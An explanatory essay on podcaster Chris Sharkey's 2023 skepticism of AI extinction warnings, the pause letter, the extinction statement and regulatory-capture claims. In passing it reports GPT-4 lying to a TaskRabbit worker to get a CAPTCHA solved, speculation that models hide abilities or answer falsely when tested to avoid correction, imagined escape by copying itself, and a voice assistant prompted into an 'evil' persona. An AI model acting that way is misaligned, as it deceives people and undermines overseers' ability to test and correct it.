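# Chris Sharkey's skepticism of AI existential risk and doom claims

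## Who Chris Sharkey is and what the podcast is

Chris Sharkey is an Australian software developer and company founder. He and his brother Michael host This Day in AI Podcast, a roughly weekly talk show about artificial intelligence. He builds products on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and gives his opinions of them in unscripted conversation on the show.

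Some of those opinions concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People who fear such a risk from AI are mostly thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. They worry that someone will build one before anybody has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as people intend. (On the show, "alignment" often means something narrower, training a model on human feedback.) Two documents brought this worry to a wide public in 2023. In March, the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the extinction statement, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, ranked extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

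In 2023 Sharkey distrusted warnings of this kind, mainly because he doubted their urgency and the motives behind them. He called the danger itself real. He suspected something close to regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Here that would mean rules that hold back smaller rivals and, above all, open models, which are AI models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and run. The brothers call these models "open source".

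### His trade and his stake in it

Sharkey came to the subject from marketing software. By the company's own account, three brothers, Chris, Mike and Peter, started Autopilot in Sydney in 2012. It sold a tool that automated the messages businesses send to their customers. Salesforce Ventures, an investor, listed Chris as co-founder and chief technology officer and Mike as chief executive. According to Ortto's *About us*, Chris and Mike returned to Australia in 2018 to rebuild the product from scratch, and the company was renamed Ortto in March 2022. The same page gives the company's funding as $35 million. Blackbird, another investor, now lists the company as acquired on its *Ortto* page.

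When the podcast began, Chris was a founder with paying customers and a product that already used OpenAI's models. In early March 2023 OpenAI released an API for ChatGPT, which let other companies' software send requests to the model. The brothers recorded the fourth episode of This Day in AI Podcast within hours of the news, and by then Chris had switched their software to the new model, which cost a tenth as much as the one it replaced. He thought the price was a loss leader to get firms to build their systems around the model. OpenAI could then "turn the screws later", but he thought it more likely that the company meant to profit by making its models cheaper to run. A week later, in the fifth episode, he described loading Ortto's help documents into a searchable index. A program finds the passages relevant to a customer's question and passes them to the model, which writes the answer.

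Work like this showed him where the models fail. By the end of March 2023 he had used GPT-4 heavily for a week, and in the eighth episode of This Day in AI Podcast he complained that changing a single word in a prompt could make the results inconsistent and that the model sometimes overlooked explicit instructions altogether. It was also slow, and OpenAI had so far limited his prompts to about 8,000 tokens (fragments of words), though it had advertised 32,000. He still thought it clearly better than its predecessor. These complaints from a practitioner are evidence of how the product behaved in 2023, but much weaker evidence of what a later system might do.

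The same work gave him a reason to want the models to stay available. In the seventh episode of This Day in AI Podcast, from late March 2023, he said he would hesitate to build on Google's Bard because Google had a habit of withdrawing services that businesses relied on. He would at least want his own system to work with several models. His trade used AI, but better AI also threatened it. A week later, Michael speculated that ChatGPT's new plugins might let someone rebuild any business application, including theirs. Chris replied that he was reassured for the moment, since practical limits left their business "a couple of steps away" from that. None of this refutes what he says about the labs, but when he predicts that ordinary developers will lose access to strong models, he is predicting a loss that would affect him too.

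### The show and its record

The second episode of This Day in AI Podcast, *Microsoft Bing Chat (Sydney), Does ChatGPT have Memories?*, is dated 17 February 2023, so the show had started by the middle of that month. The directory Play Podcasts, which credits the show to Sharkey and Sharkey, listed 142 episodes in May 2026, with a median length of an hour and thirteen minutes. Another directory listed 148 at about the same time. The format has hardly changed. The brothers discuss the week's releases, describe what happened when they tried them, and speculate.

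The show's blurb advertises "No PhDs" and "No Silicon Valley insights", and describes the hosts as two "proudly average tech enthusiasts". Neither is an AI researcher, but the description is also a joke, since both are founders with venture capital backing and an office in San Francisco. The blurb now appears above episodes from every year, but it was not always there. An Apple Podcasts listing under Sharkey and Sharkey, from around the show's sixty-first episode in 2024, has a plain description with no self-mockery.

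The blurb ends by crediting a sponsor, Simtheory, which sells companies a workspace where staff can switch between AI models. Its marketing text calls reliance on a single vendor a "strategic liability", and Chris made much the same point about Google's API in 2023. The hosts are plainly close to the company. The notes to This Day in AI Podcast's *We Built Microsoft Teams in 23 Minutes (And You Can Use It)* (2026) invite listeners to try "our AI-built apps" at a Simtheory web address, and in another of the podcast's posts the brothers promote Simtheory alongside a talk they gave and "things we built". Neither set of notes names Simtheory's owner, but any business that resells access to other companies' models depends on those companies continuing to offer it, so the show's sponsor now has an interest similar to the one Chris had in 2023.

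Software generated the podcast's transcripts, which are poor in places. Anthropic, the AI company, appears as "philanthropic", Ortto as "auto", and CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, as "capture". The speaker labels often change a few words late, so the start of one brother's sentence is attributed to the other. An outside service's transcript of This Day in AI Podcast's *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2026) labels the speakers only as A and B, so readers can't tell Chris from Michael without the audio. Many episodes have no transcript. The brothers also joke often, sometimes while making a serious prediction. A remark that Chris repeats across several episodes, with reasons, is therefore much better evidence of his view than a single striking line.

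### Before the pause letter

In the weeks before the pause letter, Chris sounded more like the people who would sign it than like their critic. In the fourth episode of This Day in AI Podcast, Michael asked him to explain AGI, and he described an AI that "can essentially think for itself and solve any problems". He said it would keep thinking when nobody was using it and could create its own AI models. Besides competence across many tasks, his description includes independence and the means to improve itself, the two properties that make people worry about losing control of such a system. He added that he did not fully understand the idea, and recommended *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on what might follow if machines outgrew human intelligence.

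When Michael asked whether the prospect scared him, Chris said he found it "quite exciting". But he was scared by a passage in an essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about sharing the benefits of AGI, because he did not believe anyone would share them. He expected governments and other powerful people to shut the public out, and soon. He attributed this partly to greed but more to fear, because an AI that could outsmart governments would threaten the people in charge. He urged listeners to support open models while they could. His expectation that the public would be shut out therefore rested largely on a belief that advanced AI could be dangerous.

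The following week, for the fifth episode of This Day in AI Podcast, Chris built a voice assistant that recorded his speech in a browser, transcribed it with OpenAI's Whisper, sent the text to ChatGPT and read the answer aloud in an Amazon voice. He had instructed the model to be evil and to want to take over the world. When he asked why it cared about humanity, it replied that human survival served its aim of global domination. Chris at first dismissed the result, since he had asked for it. He then changed his mind, because the model had refused to play along until he added one line of text, and somebody could deliberately build such a system and keep it in that state, like a member of a cult. That is a sound point about misuse, but it does not support the further idea, which Michael raised and Chris half accepted, that an AI left to think for itself might reach the same conclusions unprompted.

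The brothers' episode on GPT-4, which a directory entry for This Day in AI Podcast (2023) dates to 17 March 2023, is by far the darkest of the early shows. They had been reading the paper OpenAI published with the model, which described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a safety group with early access. In the test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. In the transcript of This Day in AI Podcast, Chris links this to something he had read about AI systems that hide their abilities when they know they are being tested. But the model lied to the worker to finish a task, and nothing in the story suggests that it was hiding its abilities from its testers.

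Chris mainly criticized OpenAI. The company had listed the dangers in its paper and released the model anyway, and he thought the safeguards were there mostly to prevent bad publicity. "I think they want to advance at all costs," he said. The paper recommended "quiet communications" about new capabilities, which OpenAI said would help avoid speeding up a race between labs. Chris read this as a plan to play the capabilities down, and noted that a large public launch had followed. He thought the section on racing was the company's "true concern", because OpenAI wanted to stay ahead of competing models. He was also critical of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded with a stated focus on safety. Michael called the company "full of shit". Chris complained more narrowly that it could not keep its privacy promises because it did not understand how its own model worked.

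Chris's attack on motives rested on an argument about control, which he took from an essay by the scientist Stephen Wolfram. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to learn what it will do is to run it. Chris reasoned that a large neural network is such a system, that its makers cannot write reliable rules for something they cannot explain, and that a sufficiently capable model will get around any rules they do write, perhaps by reprogramming itself or instructing a copy. He thought AI systems would be training themselves within the year, "if not already", and that people would then be unable to stop them. He thought the systems would eventually acquire goals of their own, and that the first might be money, electricity and hardware.

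The argument is rushed in the middle. Developers can change how a network behaves without being able to explain it, and Chris himself said at the start of the episode that OpenAI had trained away much of the wild behaviour of the early GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He replied that such fixes work only while people still understand part of the machine. He offered this as a forecast, and it may turn out to be right. He also described GPT-4 as a convolutional network, a design best known from image recognition, when it is a transformer. The mistake does not damage the argument, but it shows that he was careless with technical detail.

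Michael proposed that everyone pick a date, stop, and consider whether to legislate. Chris answered that the people at OpenAI had no intention of stopping. He expected regulation to arrive after many generally intelligent systems were already running, and he expected access for himself and anyone else without inside connections to shrink "to almost zero". By the end, Michael was teasing him for going from "really positive" to "complete conspiracy theorist" in seven days, and Chris joked that he probably needed some sunlight while there still was any.

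Two weeks later, on 31 March, Michael opened the eighth episode of This Day in AI Podcast by recalling that listeners had called the two of them "Luddites" and "Doomsayers" after the GPT-4 show. Chris joked that they oscillated between thinking humanity was on its way up one week and "these bastards, they're gonna kill us all" the next. Michael said he had lost sleep over GPT-4 when it came out, but the limitations he ran into once he started building with it had calmed him down, at least in the short term. Chris agreed and listed the faults he had found that week.

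## The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The pause letter had been public for two days when the brothers discussed it in the eighth episode of This Day in AI Podcast. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public and verifiable six-month halt on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research could continue.

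To justify the pause, the institute asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate even the fulfilling jobs, build minds that might outnumber and replace humans, or risk losing control of civilization. It criticized labs for racing to build systems that even their makers could not reliably control. OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced labs might "at some point" need to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models, and the institute replied, "That point is now." Alongside the pause, it wanted developers and policymakers to work on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for AI-made content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

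Michael read out the names of some famous signers, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. The chief executives of Stability AI, which makes image generators, and the photo agency Getty Images had also signed, as had leading academics. One was Yoshua Bengio, whose research institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on the day of the episode, the Future of Life Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signers. It also admitted that the letter had leaked early and that pranksters had added false names. Michael had at first wondered whether the letter was fake, and Chris said that a day later he might have taken it for an April Fool's joke.

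### What Chris thought the signers wanted

Chris first thought the institute had created the risk and was now telling everyone to stop. He had mistaken it for something like an AI lab. It is a think tank, founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Michael admitted he had never heard of it before that week.

The signers who worked in AI puzzled Chris more. The "only conclusion" he could draw was that they had seen stronger systems than the public had and were panicking. Otherwise it seemed like "odd PR" to be so involved in AI and then call for a halt. His remark doesn't fit the cynical view that warnings about AI are advertising, because he thought signing was bad publicity and, at least for a moment, took it as a sign of real alarm. He was harsher about the extinction statement two months later. But his guess about secret systems could explain only a few insiders' signatures.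 The institute argued from published work, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4, and most of the professors who signed had no access to unreleased models.

He also suspected that people wanted to be seen as part of the AI movement, and that the letter was just "the flavour of the week". *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) examined why people signed. For a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people, mostly early signers, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the signers. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, but he signed because the prominent names gave the letter a chance of public impact. So some signers did want to join something conspicuous, but they did it to get the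 attention of developers, regulators and the public. Many worried less about extinction than about misinformation, fraud and lost jobs. The interviews are weak evidence about the company bosses Chris had in mind, because the participants were volunteers describing their own motives and many were academics.

Chris came back most often to competition. He said his "sceptical side" thought the signers did not intend to slow down themselves and wanted to slow others, especially those building open models. Developers were training small models on the output of large ones and getting surprisingly good results. He read out a list of these small models, and Michael quoted a programmer's guess that training a model the size of Meta's smallest LLaMA would now cost $85,000. Chris thought the leading companies feared losing control of "their baby". He reasoned that they could not stop people from running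 the models, so they would go after the hardware, and he pointed to the letter's passage on computing power as proof that somebody had thought this through.

The pause itself would not have affected any model on his list, since all of them were weaker than GPT-4. Chris partly recognized this. Earlier in the episode, he had said that a pause would just give people outside the big companies time to catch up. That would make it an odd way to hold them back. His suspicion better fits the proposal to track computing power, because a register of large computing clusters could become a permit system. But the institute had asked for "oversight and tracking", and Chris spoke as if it wanted to ban people from owning the machines.

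Some signers had doubts about open models for reasons that had little to do with market share. Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist and lifelong supporter of open-source software, told Struckman and Kupiec that he found it "deeply uncomfortable" to consider whether systems like GPT-4 should be open. He worried most that countries would turn them into weapons. The head of Stability AI signed even though his company was known for giving away its image models.

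Michael noted that OpenAI's leaders had not signed and wondered whether OpenAI had secretly written the letter to hold everyone else back. Chris said only that the petition was "very convenient" for the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, its own staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. The institute says the other signers learned of the letter when it asked them to sign. OpenAI also had more to lose than anyone from a ban on training anything stronger than its own newest model. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) argued that the moratorium would have stalled the company while everyone else, "most notably Musk", caught up.

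Musk is the best evidence for Chris's theory. IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) reported that a Nevada business filing gave 9 March 2023 as the founding date of his AI company and named him as its director. He had therefore registered a competitor to OpenAI before he backed the pause. The filing became public in mid-April, and he announced the company on 12 July. OpenAI alleges that he spent the months between recruiting researchers. OpenAI was his opponent in court, so its account of his motives deserves caution, but the dates do not depend on it. During the trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk why he had not disclosed the new company when he signed. He answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Chris knew none of this in March 2023, but his description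 of people who would not slow down themselves fits Musk very well.

It fits less well with the idea that the target was open models. Musk's rival was OpenAI, whose models were closed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) recorded his side's claim that he had started xAI out of a "longstanding" commitment to open-source AI. That claim is also open to doubt, because Musk conceded at the trial that the advanced versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were not open, though he promised that they would be. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out in her closing argument, reported in KTVU's *Live updates*, that Musk had also launched xAI as a for-profit. The jury sided with OpenAI, but its verdict did not settle why Musk had signed the letter three years earlier.

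Musk's signature is one of the 31,810 that the institute now lists, and his business interests do not explain why Bengio signed. Chris admitted that he had not looked through the signatures, and he judged the signers by the handful of celebrities and executives Michael read out. He also called the effort "very American centric", but Bengio's institute is in Quebec and the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed came from five continents.

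### Whether a pause could have worked

Chris made a stronger argument when he asked what anyone could get done in six months. He listed the proposed regulators, watermarks, tracking of computing power and rules for leaked models. He thought setting up the regulators alone would take far longer, since governments had needed about twenty years to regulate the internet even decently, and the rules still differed from country to country.

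He had misread the timetable slightly. The institute intended the governance work to run alongside the pause, and only the safety protocols had to be finished during it. Still, it conceded his main point on the day the episode came out, writing that the government measures "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the pause would create the political will to start on them. It did not explain in either document what would restrain the labs if the pause ended before the regulators were ready.

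He next objected that people in the Iron Age did not refuse to make weapons and better cooking implements in case iron changed society. The institute had counterexamples, among them human cloning and changes to the human germline, the DNA that people pass on to their children. Its closest parallel was recombinant DNA, made by splicing genes from different organisms. Biologists halted some of this work in the 1970s, agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975 and then resumed it. Scientists have therefore paused a promising technology before, and Chris's claim is too sweeping. But much of gene splicing was still in university laboratories at the time of Asilomar, whereas the AI labs in 2023 were competing to sell a popular product, and he was right that people who had built their careers on the technology would not simply stop.

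Michael then read out a tweet by the investor Bill Ackman, who said that a pause would give "the bad guys" six months to catch up. Chris found it dramatic but true. The institute replied to this objection that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they might not be able to control. The first answer is weaker now, because in 2026 Encode, an AI policy group, put Chinese companies' models about eight months behind those of the leading labs. A six-month halt by the leaders alone could close most of that gap. But the institute had asked "all key actors" to pause, so the objection depends on whether China would have joined and how anyone could have checked.

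Chris also expected governments to do nothing serious until AI caused a disaster. He said the politicians then working on a TikTok bill did not understand even the basics of that technology. Some signers were as pessimistic. Isola told Struckman and Kupiec that many people believe "you need the first catastrophe to regulate it", although he was fairly optimistic about the US government. Chris's claim was already doubtful as a general rule, because the European Union was working on its AI Act when he spoke, and it adopted the law in 2024 without waiting for a catastrophe.

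Sharkey was right on the main point, that no pause would come. His description of the letter as meaningless and a "futile gesture" is harder to defend, since most of the signers Struckman and Kupiec spoke to had wanted attention and got it. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* called the letter a milestone in bringing existential dread about AI to a mainstream audience. The Future of Life Institute said UNESCO had already used it to press governments for faster progress on AI ethics. Peter Reiner, a signer who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it had given companies a justification for being more cautious, but admitted that nobody could know whether they had slowed down. By September 2025 the institute was asking for much more, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public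 support. That statement has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

### Yudkowsky's article and the twenty-year concession

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned that advanced AI would kill everyone, thought the letter asked for too little. Michael read two paragraphs from Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), which had just appeared in TIME. Yudkowsky predicted that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, every human and all other life on Earth would soon die. He complained that OpenAI planned to leave the alignment problem to a future AI and that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had no plan. Elsewhere in the article, he argued that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to make large training runs less likely.

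"It's very hyperbolic," Chris said. He added that, right now, people could just unplug the computers. He could imagine AI being everywhere in the future, but he didn't think everyone would instantly be killed.

This is a fair answer about GPT-4, but it doesn't work well against Yudkowsky, who was writing about a much more capable system. Two weeks earlier, Chris himself had imagined such a system escaping control by instructing a copy of itself. An off switch does little good once copies are running elsewhere. Unplugging AI would also be hardest in the future he described, where it is everywhere. He may well be right that Yudkowsky was far too certain and that a disaster need not be sudden or total, but he gave no reason to expect a milder one.

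Michael was not satisfied either. He said nearly everyone involved in AI, from Altman to Musk, admitted there was some chance, maybe 5%, that nobody would manage to align a superhuman system. He thought that was a lot, and he disliked seeing people who raised it shouted down as Luddites. Chris agreed, and placed himself between those who wanted to stop everything and those who saw no concern. If AGI might arrive in the next twenty years, he said, "we absolutely need to start the discussions now", because regulation moves so slowly.

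He had used the same slow pace of rulemaking as an argument against the letter. But if rules take twenty years to write and AGI might arrive within twenty years, there is no time to spare, which makes a delay in training more attractive. Chris concluded only that people should start talking. He therefore disagreed with the signers mostly about whether a halt was achievable, and many of them doubted that as much as he did. He also did not think the stakes were small. At the end of the episode, Michael compared the race for AGI to the race for the first nuclear weapon, and Chris said that AGI was "more powerful than a weapon" because it would go on to invent things.

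### Whether the public lost access

Chris's boldest prediction, which he had been making for weeks, was that the public would lose access to strong models. He called the letter "the first step" towards this, and still expected the restrictions to tighten as models approached general intelligence. He told listeners to become "AI hoarders" and save models, data and research papers while they could. He also admitted that he had underrated open models, which he now thought were "more important than anything".

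Within four months Meta had released Llama 2, a stronger open model, and This Day in AI Podcast's episodes from late July 2023 include "Llama 2 Unleashed" and "Llama2 Overtakes ChatGPT". Access to closed models also widened, and OpenAI said in its 2025 filing that hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT for free every week. By 2026 the best open models came from Chinese companies and were only months behind those of the leading labs, so anyone with enough hardware could download something far better than GPT-4, the model Chris had feared losing. His point about hardware still has some force, because the largest of these open models need much more than an ordinary laptop.

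Chris tied the restrictions to the approach of AGI and gave no date, so he can still say that the real test lies ahead. Part of what he feared has happened. The leading American labs keep the weights of their best models to themselves, and people can use those models only on the companies' terms. But the pause letter did not cause this. OpenAI's founders had already agreed in January 2016 that it would make sense to be "less open" as they got closer to building AI. According to KTVU's account of the closing arguments, the company removed the open-source aim from its founding certificate in 2022 to avoid speeding up its competitors, a motive close to the one Chris suspected.

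He was also right that a lead would be hard to protect when rivals can train on a model's answers. In the episode he repeated an unconfirmed claim that Google had trained its chatbot, Bard, on ChatGPT's output. According to Encode, Musk seemed to admit under oath three years later that xAI "partly" trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and suggested that all AI companies did the same with their competitors' models.

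## The May 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. In a single sentence, the center wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Unlike the letter, the statement did not call for a pause. The center explained that people found it hard to talk about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to show how many experts took them seriously. DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the sentence did not specify what the dangers were, how to reduce them or who should do it.

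The statement was short enough that people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it. Sam Altman, who had not signed the pause letter, signed it, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio headed the list. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign.

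The brothers discussed the statement in early June on the seventeenth episode of This Day in AI Podcast. Chris granted that AI was "an existential threat" and "really serious". He objected to the word "extinction" as emotionally charged, because it suggested to him that everyone would suddenly be gone. The two terms do differ, because some people could survive an existential catastrophe. The center had named only the worst outcome, but it had not said that extinction would be quick.

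### The argument from continued building

Chris called the warnings "totally self-serving". He argued that people who feared their own product would stop making it, and that they could shut down or slow their company without a law. The labs were still building and promoting the technology while telling governments that they might not be able to control it. He concluded that they wanted rules for other people, "in particular, open source". He had suspected the same of the pause letter's signers, but now he also said he did not believe the labs "genuinely care" about extinction. He thought they were exaggerating the danger to get a reaction from governments. "It's working," he said, and a few minutes later he mentioned that Australia's government had announced legislation on AI.

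Michael gave Chris the labs' answer that if OpenAI or DeepMind stopped, "some other bad guy might not stop", and the bad guys would then be in control. Chris compared this to a man who builds nuclear weapons because somebody else will build them anyway. He asked why the labs would keep making "the instruments of our destruction" if they thought that was what they were making.

A hypothetical lab head might believe that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction if her lab stays in the race and a 12% chance if it leaves, because less careful labs would then set the pace. She thinks her work is part of a terrible gamble, but she keeps going because leaving would raise the risk. If she also thinks that a law binding every lab would cut the risk to 5%, she will ask for it. She can sincerely warn about AI while building it and lobbying for such a law.

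Her reasoning holds only if the risk is lower with her lab than without it. If her lab's presence makes everyone else hurry, the risk might be 12% with her and 10% without her, and Chris would be right to ask why she doesn't quit. Nobody can measure either figure, and a founder with a fortune at stake has a financial incentive to believe that her lab lowers the risk. But sincere and cynical labs would both probably keep building, so doing so is weak evidence of what they believe.

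The nuclear comparison has the same weakness. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and left in 1944 after learning that Germany would not build one. He feared the weapon the whole time he worked on it. A fairer test of a lab's sincerity might be whether it would stop if its careless rivals stopped.

Michael then made a stronger argument against the labs' case than Chris's analogy. Two countries with nuclear weapons can deter each other, he said, but an AI that nobody controls "is the nuke". If he is right, a careful lab's system does not cancel out a careless lab's system and may only add a second danger. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* similarly called the need to race towards a dangerous technology imaginary. It cited an article by the researcher Katja Grace, who compared AI developers to a crowd standing on thin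 ice with treasure on the far shore. Even a selfish person should tread carefully, because sprinting may break the ice under everyone. The center also criticized Microsoft's chief executive for celebrating the race. The organization behind the statement therefore shared some of Chris's impatience with the companies whose leaders had signed it.

Near the end of the episode, Chris used the race argument himself. After Michael read out a report that Japan would not enforce copyright on AI training data, Chris said that countries that regulate themselves will slow down compared with countries that "just don't care". He compared this to Australia closing coal plants while China and India build them. He was describing what happens and did not say he approved. But if a country that restrains itself can fall behind others, so can a lab, and he had dismissed that possibility when Michael raised it.

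### The signers without a lab

Chris spoke of the signers as though they all ran AI companies, but Hinton no longer worked for one. He had left Google at the start of May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He was sincere by Chris's own test, because he had become frightened and stopped. Leaving was a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for Altman, since he was 75 and most of his career was behind him, but he also no longer had rivals to hold back by signing.

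Many other signatories were in a similar position. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Andrew Barto, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning; and Martin Hellman, another Turing Award winner. The center's newsletter mentions climate scientists, philosophers and specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons, from more than two dozen countries including China and Russia. A wish to suppress open models does not explain why a climate scientist would sign, although academics have interests too, such as reputation and research money, and sincere people can be wrong.

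Judging people by their interests would also count against some of those who refused to sign. Meta was giving away its models, so a cynic could say LeCun had a commercial reason to play down the danger, but that would be an equally poor reason to ignore his arguments.

### The case against urgency

Chris also had an objection that did not depend on anyone's motives. He worked with the models every day and saw a gap between what people said AI could do in theory and what it could do in practice. He cited flaws in the technology, a lack of the chips needed for "a true explosion", and the time needed to make the systems more efficient. Later he added that researchers were still trying very different approaches, including small models trained on dense data, ever larger models, and models that read images directly. He did not expect AI to take the next step for humans while they were still working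 out what it was.

He admitted that he had sometimes talked as if the danger were imminent. In March he had thought AI systems would be training themselves within the year. By June he did not think it was so urgent that "we need to solve it this year". But he said he still strongly believed that AI would one day improve itself and run as millions of copies.

The chip shortage was Sharkey's weakest reason for calm, because money can buy more chips. He partly saw this himself when Michael read out a report that OpenAI was short of them. He found the shortage odd because a company like that surely had the money and access to get what it needed. Two years later, OpenAI was expanding a $500 billion data center project, according to *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025).

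Sharkey was right that nobody had to solve the problem in 2023, but the signers had not set a deadline. The Center for AI Safety had asked for the same sort of priority that governments give to pandemics, which they prepare for without knowing when the next one will come. His argument works better against a demand for an immediate halt.

He also questioned the assumption that an AI would automatically try to destroy humanity, and joked about Bender, the robot in *Futurama* who wants to kill all humans. He thought the truth would probably lie between the extremes, and that an AI "might think helping is better". He said it might be a mistake to assume the worst and hold back the technology now.

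People who worry about advanced AI don't need to assume it would be hostile, which nobody has shown. DW summarized four routes to disaster that Bengio had described, none of which starts with a hostile AI. A malicious person might tell an AI to do harm. An AI might pursue a badly specified goal, or take a harmful intermediate step toward a harmless one. Competition among AI systems might also favour the ones that behave selfishly, much as natural selection does among animals.

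Chris described something close to the first route in the same episode. He said that he regularly asked different models for a plan to take over the world, and that their plans always began with seizing politicians' social media accounts and spreading misinformation. Like the evil voice assistant he had built in March, these answers are evidence about misuse more than about a model's own goals. He also made the more worrying prediction that clever AI systems would recognize when their makers were testing their values, and would give false answers to avoid being "neutered". Developers would struggle to correct such a system even if it wasn't hostile to them, so his doubts about hostility should have reassured him less than they did.

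### What Altman asked for

Two weeks before the statement, Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke those licenses (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Models would have to pass safety tests before release, and independent experts would audit them. Such a regime could protect an established company, since competitors would need a license.

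But Altman asked the senators to spare the groups that Chris thought were the target. He did not want to slow down startups, researchers or open-source projects, though he said they might still need some rules. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," he said, and on Google and the few others in the lead. Another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, immediately said he agreed with everything Altman had said and added another danger, that such rules could lead to regulatory capture and "keep out the little players".

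A different exchange supports Chris's case more. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to dominate AI. Altman saw both benefits and dangers, and said one benefit was that the authorities would have fewer companies to watch at the leading edge. He wanted enough companies to give consumers a choice, but he was comfortable with a small group at the top. He was less keen on rules written by others. According to DW, he had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI law, then partly retracted the threat.

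By 8 May 2025, when Altman next testified in the Senate, he had changed his position. Introducing the *Transcript* (2025) of that hearing, the journalist Lima-Strong wrote that Altman thought it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst quoted in Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, understood him to be rejecting government approval before release, which is a narrower objection because a company can test its own models without permission. Either objection is hard to reconcile with the licensing agency Altman had proposed two years earlier. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needed the government's standards institute to support the development of standards, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's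 *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

Altman said he had learned more about how the world works and had become more afraid of rules that went too far. Goldman observed that he had mentioned safety dozens of times in 2023 and that the subject was notably absent in 2025, when the senators mainly wanted to hear about beating China. Anyone who doubted his sincerity in 2023 can reasonably feel vindicated. But the reversal fits less well with the theory that he wanted licenses to keep out competitors. OpenAI was far larger by 2025 and better able to pay for compliance, so a license would have protected it more than before, yet he argued against one. He may have told each set of senators what suited his company at the time, which is also a cynical explanation but differs from Chris's.

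### The capture charge since 2025

The laws that American states have passed require much less than Altman asked for in 2023. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller developers of very large models still have some reporting duties, but the main burden falls on the largest companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), reported that developers above that threshold must publish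 safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

Neither law requires a license or forbids companies to release model weights. The leading labs did not act together either. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly, and that OpenAI had reportedly pressured the bill's supporters with legal threats. Anthropic may have been thinking of its reputation. Amodei told the public broadcaster KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it, according to *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Even so, the law barely affects small companies, so it would be a poor way to hold them back.

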